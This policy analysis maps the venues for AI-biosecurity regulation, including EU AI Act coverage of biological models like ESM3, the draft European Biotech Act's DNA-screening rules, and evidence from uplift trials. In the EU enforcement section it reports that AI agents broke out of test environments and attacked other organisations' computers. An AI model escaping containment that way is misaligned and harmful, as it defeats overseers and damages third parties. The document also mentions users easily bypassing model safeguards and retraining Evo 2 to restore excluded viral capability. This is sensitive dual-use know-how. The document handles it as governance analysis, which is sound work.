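# Where AI-biosecurity rules are made and who can influence them: the EU, the United States, international bodies and proposals for a new partnership

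## What rules are at issue, and what makes a venue worth approaching?

Biosecurity means preventing people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents deliberately or without permission. Experts at the meeting behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) observed that many existing biosecurity frameworks assume only a few well-resourced institutions could do this. Artificial intelligence may weaken that assumption, and several kinds of body are now writing rules in response: the European Union, US federal agencies, Congress and the state legislatures, the parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, technical standards committees, and the government institutes that test AI models. Each is a venue, meaning a body or procedure in which someone can make, change or block a rule. Venues differ widely in what they can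 decide and how easily outsiders can reach them.

### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and EU law has a legal definition of the term. The worry is that a chatbot could let more people attempt a biological attack by explaining a method or working out why an experiment failed.

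A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological material. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from across the living world and generates new DNA sequences much as a chatbot generates text (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). A beginner would get little from such a tool. The worry is about severity, because experts might one day use one to help design an agent worse than anything in nature.

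General-purpose models and specialist tools are getting harder to tell apart. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, a general-purpose model, had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an early step in making a drug, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A rule that covers only one kind will therefore miss some of what the other can do, and it will miss more as people connect chatbots to specialist tools.

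### Where a rule can act

The most obvious point of control is the model. A rule can require its developer to test it before release, block dangerous requests, or put the riskiest functions under managed access, which limits them to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already run such programmes voluntarily, and Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported. These measures depend on the developer controlling how the model is used, which is no longer possible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open models are common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5% of those it classed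 as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

A rule can also apply earlier, to the training data. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and that the model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. This gives some protection, but not much. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data and recovered a modest part of the ability, according to Chan and colleagues. This is why there are proposals to restrict the most dangerous pathogen data at its source. Nobody knows how much such restrictions would achieve because, as Scientific American reported, it is unclear whether a model must be trained on a particular virus or could work it out from a general collection of viral genomes.

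The next point comes when a design leaves the computer and someone has to turn the sequence into physical DNA, which most people buy from a company. Synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before the company makes or ships anything dangerous. Unlike rules about models, it works whichever model produced the design, and even if no model did. According to Chan and colleagues, its weakness is that many screening systems look for resemblance to known hazards, while AI can produce working sequences that resemble them less.

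The last group of rules covers how research is funded and conducted. A funder can attach conditions to its grants, as the US National Institutes of Health has done for purchases of synthetic DNA. Such conditions apply to the university laboratories where many open biological tools originate, but not to privately funded work. Rules on conduct can go further and prohibit some experiments. For example, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University think nobody should use AI to generate the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or people, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

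RAND, a US think tank, argued for using many such controls together in a report of 18 August 2026. The report focuses on extreme events, at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In a discussion of the report published by RAND (2026), its lead author, Steph Guerra, described three ways AI could contribute to such an event: making a weapon easier to acquire, helping someone get past biosecurity controls, and enabling designs that do not exist in nature. The report proposes nine measures to counter these risks. Some limit access to information or materials, others detect signs of misuse, and the rest are meant to deter it. Guerra wants this many because somebody can get around any one of them.

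The report's matching of measures to attackers, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, is more useful for choosing a venue. A lack of information or materials may stop a lone person with little money but will not stop a state, so RAND relies on deterrence against states. It counts public-health preparedness as part of deterrence, because an attack that would achieve less is less tempting. RAND also calls for a central system for sharing warning signs. A person who tries several models and orders from several suppliers may look harmless to each company, and only someone who sees all the traces would notice the pattern. No company can build such a system alone, and few public bodies could, because a single body rarely has authority over models, data, DNA orders and grants.

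### How strong the evidence of risk is

The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers. Without being taught the methods, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate how a virologist builds a virus from its known genetic sequence.

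AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the gap was just short of statistical significance, and tended to get further through each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

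This result does not prove that chatbots are harmless in a laboratory. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Chan and colleagues point to a later analysis whose authors think the field overrates hands-on skill as a barrier.

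The results differ for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with the internet alone and just over 17% for those with AI, an odds ratio of 4.16. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had worked without it.

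The cohorts were small, with 10 people without a science background and 47 with one, and no one did any laboratory work. The gain was also missing from one long virology design task, where people without AI scored slightly higher. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but they measured only whether participants showed signs of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

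The third result concerns biological models. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, a small and very well-studied phage, and they trained the models further on some 14,000 genomes from its family. They built and tested 285 of the thousands of resulting designs, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses, according to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature spark medical hope*. A mixture of the new phages killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to natural ΦX174.

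AI can help write a whole viral genome that works, but Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that this does not mean it can design a pandemic virus. The researchers stayed close to a simple, known template and excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data. A dangerous human virus would need further properties, including the ability to spread between people and escape the immune system. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it works. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre rates the risk below that of ordinary language models, because someone must test each design in a laboratory, one at a time.

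Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Researchers can test hacking on a computer, but the decisive experiment in biology would be to watch somebody build a weapon, and Guerra told The Irish Times that nobody can run that experiment. Rule-makers will have to act on partial evidence or wait for evidence that nobody can safely gather.

### Who wants what

AI developers want to sell their models to laboratories and drug companies without supplying an attacker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building access programmes on the safety protocols that pharmaceutical companies already follow. The idea is sensible, and it also suits Anthropic commercially because its best customers would qualify for access.

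The builders of biological models have less in common with one another. Drug and biotechnology companies mostly keep their tools and data private for commercial reasons, so a rule on access would change little for them. University groups often publish everything so that other scientists can check and extend the work, and a rule against open release would affect them most. They are not opposed to safeguards in general, and the team behind the phage study has called for more effective biosecurity.

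Synthesis companies make the DNA that laboratories need to test a design. Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, lists the preprint of the phage study, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025), among the publications that used its products. Screening costs money and can delay an order, so every company has reason to want any screening duty to be cheap, and a company that screens carefully has good reason to want its competitors held to the same duty.

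Most scientists want data and tools without a long wait for permission. The RAND paper accepts that restrictions could slow research, and Guerra proposes tiered access, which would require a check only for the data most open to misuse. Some scientists also worry that too little restriction could harm science. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that there is no consensus on how large the risk is, but that a single serious accident would destroy public trust in science for years.

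Campaign groups and policy institutes generally want precautions before the evidence is complete. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, told the same newspaper that he expects a major AI incident within a year, possibly involving a bioweapon. He did not estimate how likely the worst case is. He also co-wrote the study of computer-based tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial. Officials who hear both studies cited should know about these connections, though neither discredits the research.

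Governments want new medicines, a strong biotechnology industry and protection from attack, but different ministries usually pursue these aims. An outsider may therefore find an ally in one department and an opponent in another. The Federation of American Scientists' experts complained that responsibility is scattered among agencies, jurisdictions and private companies, and that competition between the United States and China limits what governments will agree to.

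### Six questions for comparing venues

Leverage here means how much an outsider can change a rule that matters with a given amount of effort. Six questions help to judge it, and an invented case shows how they work. Suppose a research council funds most university biology in a mid-sized country. It has published a draft condition that anyone who uses its money to train a model on virus genomes must release that model through managed access only. A microbiologist who works on phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, thinks the draft is too broad because it covers them.

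1. *Can the body bind anyone?* Some venues make law, some attach conditions to money, and others can only advise. The council cannot fine a laboratory, but it can withhold a grant, and for a university group that is close to compulsion.

2. *Whom does it reach?* A strict rule that misses the people who matter is worth little. This one reaches every laboratory that the council funds and no company at all, nor anyone abroad. Still, university groups release many of the open tools that worry RAND, so the reach is better than it looks.

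3. *Is a decision open now?* An argument has most effect while a text is in draft. Here the council accepts comments for ten weeks. After that, the microbiologist would have to persuade it to reopen a settled question.

4. *How can an outsider get in?* The route may be a public consultation, a seat on an expert panel, or a sympathetic government that will carry the point. Anyone may write to the council. It also has a vacancy for a working scientist on its biosafety panel, which drafts the final wording, and that seat is worth more than a letter.

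5. *How fast does it act?* Models change within months and rules seldom do. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting remarked that research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The council's condition would apply to new grants from January, but existing grants run for up to four years, so full coverage would take that long.

6. *How easily is the result undone?* A treaty or a statute is hard to repeal, whereas an agency can often withdraw its guidance in an afternoon. The council revises its conditions every year, and a new research minister could tell it to drop this one.

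The council is an excellent venue for the microbiologist because the decision is open, the route to influencing it is short, and an exemption for phages would settle most of her complaint. A campaign group that wants to bind the large AI companies should spend its time elsewhere, because a poor answer to the second question outweighs good answers to the third and fourth. The six answers can't simply be added up, because their weight depends on what the outsider is trying to change. A comment on the council's grant condition could also help shape a law, since the national parliament may well borrow the council's definition of a high-risk biological model if it later needs one.

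## Does the EU AI Act cover biological AI models, and who can change that?

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. The chapter binds any organisation that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce the chapter, and it does so through its AI Office.

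Chapter V requires all providers, the Act's word for those who put a model on the market under their own name, to document how they built it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so a biological model that does not count as general-purpose cannot count as a systemic risk, however much harm it could do.

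For that reason, most biological AI models fall outside the law as the Commission currently interprets it. The Commission can change its interpretation, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative one.

### The legal test, applied to ESM3

ESM3 is a protein model that EvolutionaryScale launched in June 2024. According to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3, a milestone AI model for biology*, it had used more computing power than any other known biology model at the time. A user supplies part of a protein's description (its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function) and the model fills in the rest, which lets scientists design proteins that do not exist in nature. ESM3 comes in three versions, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are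 available only through EvolutionaryScale's own service, which filters requests for safety.

EvolutionaryScale reports that training the largest version of ESM3 took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations of training. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure for the smallest version, apparently by mistake. Training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. The smallest version has a seventieth of the parameters, so on the same data it would have needed only about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate is rough, but one step of the test depends on which figure is used.

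Whether the Act covers a biological model depends first on Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other people's products. The protein model ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since laboratories already feed its designs into other software. The first two are harder to judge because the Act never explains what generality means. A model that can do many things, but only with proteins, could be considered either general or narrow.

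The European Commission wanted a test that developers could check easily, so paragraph 17 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two signs that a model is general-purpose: training compute above 10²³ FLOP, and an ability to generate language (as text or audio) or to turn text into images or video. The largest ESM3 model used about ten times that much compute, while the downloadable version probably used less than the threshold. Neither clearly meets the second criterion, because both produce protein sequences and structures. Paragraph 19 explains that models trained on language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. This reasoning is hard to apply to anything except human language.

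Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the two signs is still not general-purpose if it does only a few things well, and a model that does not meet them can "exceptionally" qualify if it is general enough. The guidelines give the examples of a chess model and a model of weather patterns or physical systems, which are out of scope if they can do only a narrow set of tasks. Both are trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 closely matches these examples, but the match is less exact than they suggest, because ESM3 designs proteins, predicts their structure and annotates their function, a wider range of tasks than playing chess. None of the examples concerns biology, so the Commission still has some discretion over biological models.

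Even if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, it would fall below the compute threshold in Article 51. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of that, and few biological models come closer. In the talk *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, Hopkins counted about 360 biological models and ranked ESM3 first for compute.

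The Commission can also designate a model individually, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the type of inputs and outputs among these criteria. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the annex names biological sequences as an example of such a type. The annex also refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots.

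The power to designate covers only general-purpose models, and ESM3 probably doesn't qualify as one under paragraph 17. If it did, it would have a real chance of designation.

### The case for covering it

Melissa Hopkins, a lawyer at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is concerned that the EU AI Act regulates chatbots but misses the biological AI models that might make an attack worse. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) proposes two ways for the AI Office to close this gap without new legislation.

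Hopkins's first option is to read "language" in paragraph 17 as including the language of proteins or DNA. ESM3 processes and generates sequences whose order carries meaning, and nothing in paragraph 17 limits language to human language. A footnote slightly supports her reading, because the Commission counts computer code as text and so already goes beyond ordinary speech and writing. Paragraph 19 is harder to reconcile with it. The Commission chose language because people can use it to explain a laboratory method or argue a point, and nobody uses a protein sequence for either, though it does store biological information. The Commission could adopt Hopkins's reading, but it would also have to rewrite its reasons.

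The second route uses the exception in paragraph 20. Hopkins argues that ESM3 is general within biology because it stores a great deal of biological knowledge and can reason across sequence, structure and function. This argument fits the text better and has some support outside the law. The research institute Epoch AI puts ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2 in the general-purpose category of its database, together with leading chatbots (*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*). This classification has no legal force, but it shows that specialists see a difference between ESM3 and a tool that does one job.

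Hopkins also argues that narrow biological models can count as general because people chain them together, using one model's output as the next one's input. This argument is less convincing, because almost any software can form part of a chain, and the Act treats usefulness in later products as a separate condition from generality. If the Commission accepted the argument, it would have trouble excluding any model.

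Qureshi and colleagues reach a similar position from the Act itself. Under Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, models with at least a billion parameters that are trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts) should count as significantly general. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, so a literal reading would cover it. The same reading would also cover a large enough weather model, which the Commission has ruled out, and the examples of flexible output in Recital 99 are text, audio, images and video. The legislators wrote about biological risk elsewhere in the Act, but they seem to have had chatbots in mind when they wrote about generality.

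The paper also divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Qureshi and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and ESM3's documentation, without running tests. They acknowledge that the seven steps simplify practical obstacles such as laboratory access. They chose to assess the downloadable version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale trained after removing virus data and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. That version is the easiest to misuse in private, but it is probably the least capable with viruses.

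Other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, and Qureshi and colleagues themselves cite Peppin et al. (2025) for this view. The Commission would need better evidence than the Qureshi paper offers to defend a designation, and tests of the larger versions would provide the most useful evidence.

*The Case for ESM3* concludes that the Act does not currently regulate the model in any meaningful way. It proposes that the Commission designate ESM3 by interpreting generality more broadly, and preferably revise the guidelines at the same time. Hopkins would have new general guidance come first. She expects that if the AI Office proceeds one model at a time, its decisions will be uneven and developers who never bring their models forward will escape regulation. She is right about the order, because a designation that contradicted the Commission's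 own published guidelines would be easy to challenge in court.

### What coverage would miss, and what it would cost science

A wider reading would still exclude many biological models. The definition leaves out models that people use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act also counts a model as on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay. Hopkins thinks the research exemptions don't cover the largest ESM3 model, because they apply only to models built solely for science. They may well cover a model that a university group posts online for other scientists.

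This limits what the reform could achieve, because many open tools come from universities. A company would face duties that a laboratory with an equally capable model would not. Modified models would often not be covered either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For the largest ESM3, that would be about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone who retrained it on the missing virus data, as other researchers did with Evo 2, could do so with far less compute than that.

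Many scientists will instead object that the Act would cover too much. Lu (2025) warns that treating biological AI mainly as a misuse risk often obscures its benefits, and wants policymakers to pursue those benefits as actively as they reduce the dangers. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strict duties and that academic work would remain exempt.

Her reply works well for the first level of duties, which is mostly paperwork. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation and only have to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. A model doesn't qualify as open-source if its provider charges companies but lets academics use it free, because the Commission treats that as making money from the model. An earlier version of the open ESM3's model page carried a non-commercial licence, while the EvolutionaryScale website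 lists the permissive MIT licence.

At the second level, by contrast, the exemptions for open-source models disappear, and a provider that takes the risk seriously may have to stop offering downloads. That is a real loss for scientists who need to run the model on confidential data or adapt it to a new problem. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the model is, which is why the lack of testing matters so much.

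### What a covered developer would have to do

If the Commission designated ESM3, EvolutionaryScale would have to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to misuse it, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties would last for as long as the model is in use.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, turns these duties into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its signatories must assess risks that include biological weapons. Hopkins notes that the Code covers more severe attacks as well as more frequent ones, although the guidelines seem to leave out the biological models most likely to make an attack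 worse.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list two main documents that signatories send to the AI Office. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company manages risk, and the Model Report covers a particular model. For ESM3, the report would have to address what the model can do with dangerous proteins and what stops the wrong people from using it. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical safeguard. EvolutionaryScale could do this fairly easily for the larger versions, because it already controls access to them. It could stop offering the smallest version, but it could not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

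Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that does not sign must show the AI Office that its own methods meet the same legal duties, and can expect more questions. Companies that sign can still be fined, though the Commission may reduce the fine if they kept their commitments.

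Even if the interpretation changed immediately, ESM3's provider would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and ESM3 dates from 2024. The provider of a new biological model would not get this extra time.

### What the Commission has enforced so far

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or order its recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

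The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

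The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. By October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies and had announced no violations or penalties. It is also building secure facilities to test models itself.

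Biology has played no visible part in this. The Commission has not named the recipients, so they could include a developer of biological models, but the published subjects suggest they are the large chatbot companies. The new test facilities could matter more in the long run, because an office that can examine a protein model itself would not have to rely on the developer's account or on a paper that rates the model's risk based on documentation. The office would need staff who understand biology to do this well.

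### How outsiders can change the answer

Revising the guidelines is the quickest remedy because the Commission can do it without a vote in the European Parliament or among the member states, though a later Commission could reverse the change just as easily. The guidelines do not bind anyone directly, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines on general-purpose models yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives two dates for them, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but both look like mistakes. The guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, exactly a year before the first of those dates, and in May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no later version. Mayer Brown also describes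 the same threshold of 10²³ FLOP and the same kinds of output, so even if a new edition exists, the test that excludes ESM3 seems to be unchanged.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but it has set no date. It invites researchers, campaign groups, companies and national authorities to contribute through consultations and workshops. The last consultation on this text ran for only a month, from 22 April to 22 May 2025, which favours people who have a submission ready. The consultation did affect the final text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, found that the Commission had changed its position on several points. One change raised the compute threshold, because the draft had relied on examples of smaller models that academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for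 research.

A good submission would propose wording. The guidelines already contain worked examples, and the Commission could add one of a protein model that counts as general-purpose under paragraph 20, with the reasons. A second example could show a biological tool that remains out of scope, such as one that predicts a single property of a protein. Scientists who fear overreach have as much reason to draft the second example as campaigners have to draft the first. Meanwhile, consultations on other parts of the Act continue. In December 2026 the Commission was taking comments on draft guidelines about the new ban on AI-generated intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

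The scientific panel of 60 experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a particular model should be designated. Outsiders can't issue an alert, but a laboratory that has tested a model can publish its results and bring them to the panel's attention. The Commission does not have to agree with an alert, and the provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can also lodge a formal complaint against its provider, so a drug company using such a model has more direct access than a campaign group.

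Outsiders can also try to influence the Code of Practice. A revision could specify how companies must test chatbots for biological risk, or how they should check the identity of users who want sensitive functions. It could not bring ESM3 under the law, because the Code explains how to meet the duties but doesn't determine who has them. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, will eventually replace the Code, and companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply. The standards work therefore also matters to anyone who cares about the details of testing for biological risk.

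The Commission has a stronger tool in delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement or amend less essential parts of a law, under powers granted by that law. It can use them to change the 10²⁵ threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII. A US executive order, since withdrawn, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar EU threshold could catch large biological models without a separate decision on each. However, it would work only after the Commission had accepted that such models are general-purpose, and critics could argue that Article 51 allows new thresholds only to keep up with technical progress.

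Amending the Act would be the most durable solution. Qureshi and colleagues suggest letting the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. That would end the argument about protein language, but Parliament and the member states would have to agree.

EU legislators have just amended the Act without adding a category for biological models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI-generated intimate images. Mayer Brown's account of it lists no change to the test for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's updated *Article 51* page marks no amendment to the rules on systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after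 that. A campaigner could use that review to argue for a separate category of biological models, but any resulting law would come after it.

Other EU laws could cover biological models sooner. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding these models to the EU's list of goods and technology that need an export licence, though this would not address misuse inside the EU. They also point to the proposed European Biotech Act, in which legislators could set requirements for biological tools directly, without having to decide whether a protein model's output counts as language.

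## What is still open in the European Biotech Act?

Legislators could use the Biotech Act to regulate biological AI models directly, but the European Commission has not proposed this. The Commission proposed the Act on 16 December 2025 as a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies in every member state without further national legislation. Most of it is meant to help health biotechnology companies run clinical trials, get permits and raise money. Chapter VIII, on biosecurity, would create the EU's first common rules on who may buy dangerous synthetic DNA and set up a group of experts to monitor biological AI models. Developers of those models would have no new duties. Parliament and the member states can still change any of this.

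### What suppliers of DNA would have to do

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would restrict the "biotechnology products of concern" listed in its Annex I. Only people and organisations with a legitimate need could obtain or use these products in the EU, and suppliers would have to apply the same condition to customers abroad. According to a summary by the Spanish biotechnology industry association AseBio (2026), the list covers "sequences of concern" and benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA or RNA.

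A sequence of concern is a newly synthesised piece of DNA or RNA, at least 50 nucleotides (genetic letters) long, that meets any one of three tests. The first is that it matches a virus or a dangerous part of a bacterium on an internationally recognised control list. The second is that it comes from no listed organism, but there is good scientific reason to expect that it would make a biological agent more harmful. The third is that the customer could join it to other fragments from the same supplier to make something that meets either of the first two tests. The definition does not include harmless genes that a listed organism shares with unlisted ones.

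The test of expected harm matters most for AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble any known hazard. It is also the hardest test to apply, because nobody can reliably predict what every unfamiliar sequence will do. The annex relies on international standards, current evidence and good industry practice to judge expected harm, so two careful companies could reach different answers about the same order.

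Suppose a virologist in Lisbon orders a gene from a listed virus for vaccine research. Before supplying it, the company would have to check her identity and her university, ask what she intends to do, and judge whether she needs the gene. Her publications and her laboratory's facilities would count as evidence. The company would have to keep a record of the sale for three years. If she placed a similar order within five years, the company could skip the checks but would still have to record the order.

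Article 44 also covers suppliers that are not businesses. If the virologist sends some of the DNA to a colleague at another university, she must check the colleague much as the company checked her. Only transfers within one employer are exempt. Laboratories routinely exchange material, so scientists who want a lighter procedure for established collaborators have good reason to ask for one while the text can still be changed.

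A company that finds an order suspicious must refuse it and report it within 24 hours. Reasons for suspicion include a customer whose identity the company cannot confirm and a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job. Online marketplaces have the same duty. The reports go to a national contact point with links to the police, much as under existing EU rules on chemicals that people can use to make explosives.

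National inspectors could visit companies, demand records and place test orders. Governments could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover for a deliberate or negligent breach, compared with 3% for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. However, Article 51 sets no minimum and lets each country decide the penalties, so enforcement might range from strict to very light across countries.

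No article in the chapter expressly requires synthesis companies to screen the sequences that customers order. The duty is only implied, because a company cannot know that an order contains a sequence of concern until it has screened the order. The chapter does explicitly require every benchtop machine to contain a mechanism that screens for sequences of concern, with the database protected so that users cannot extract it. It sets no accuracy standard for either kind of screening, and Article 54 allows but does not require the Commission to issue guidance on both. Companies that already screen thoroughly have good reason to ask for an explicit duty and a common standard.

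Chapter VIII would also let the Commission recognise projects that prevent the misuse of biotechnology, or that detect engineered organisms, as "high impact" strategic projects. Those projects would get faster permits and could receive special consideration for EU money. A group that builds screening software might therefore gain from this support as well as from the demand the chapter creates.

### What the proposal would do about AI models

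An Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts chosen by the Commission, would monitor what biological AI models can do and help write guidance on using them responsibly. If it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act's scope posed a "biological systemic risk", it would have to send a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the member states. Half its members could issue an alert on their own initiative. If the AI Act did cover the model, the group would inform the Act's scientific panel instead.

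For example, the group could issue an alert about ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, which probably falls outside the AI Act. The alert would name a contact at the company and set out the facts behind the group's suspicion. The Commission and the member states would then have to take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks", but Chapter VIII does not define those measures. It gives nobody the power to demand test results from EvolutionaryScale, restrict the model or fine the company.

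The chapter also does not require AI developers to register models, test them for dangerous abilities, check who uses them or report incidents. The Commission would have to monitor the risk and propose ways to reduce it, which could include regulation. Binding rules for developers would therefore need another law, unless Parliament and the Council add them to this bill.

Lawmakers will have to revisit Articles 52 and 53 because Article 53 cites the wrong provision. It requires action after an alert under Article 52(3)(d), but that provision covers dialogue between scientists, industry and security officials. The alerts are in Article 52(4). Anyone who points out the error could also suggest what should follow an alert. A modest amendment would oblige developers to answer the Advisory Group's questions. A stronger one would let the Commission order an independent evaluation and, if the results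 were bad enough, require managed access.

Such an amendment could cover models that the AI Act exempts, including those that university groups release for other scientists. That appeals to campaigners, but many scientists would resist it because a small laboratory may have no one to run an evaluation and no money to pay for one. Legislators could address this by requiring the Commission to pay for any test it orders from a non-commercial developer.

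### How the bill becomes law, and where outsiders can get in

The Biotech Act follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. The Commission writes the first draft, but Parliament and the Council must both approve the final text.

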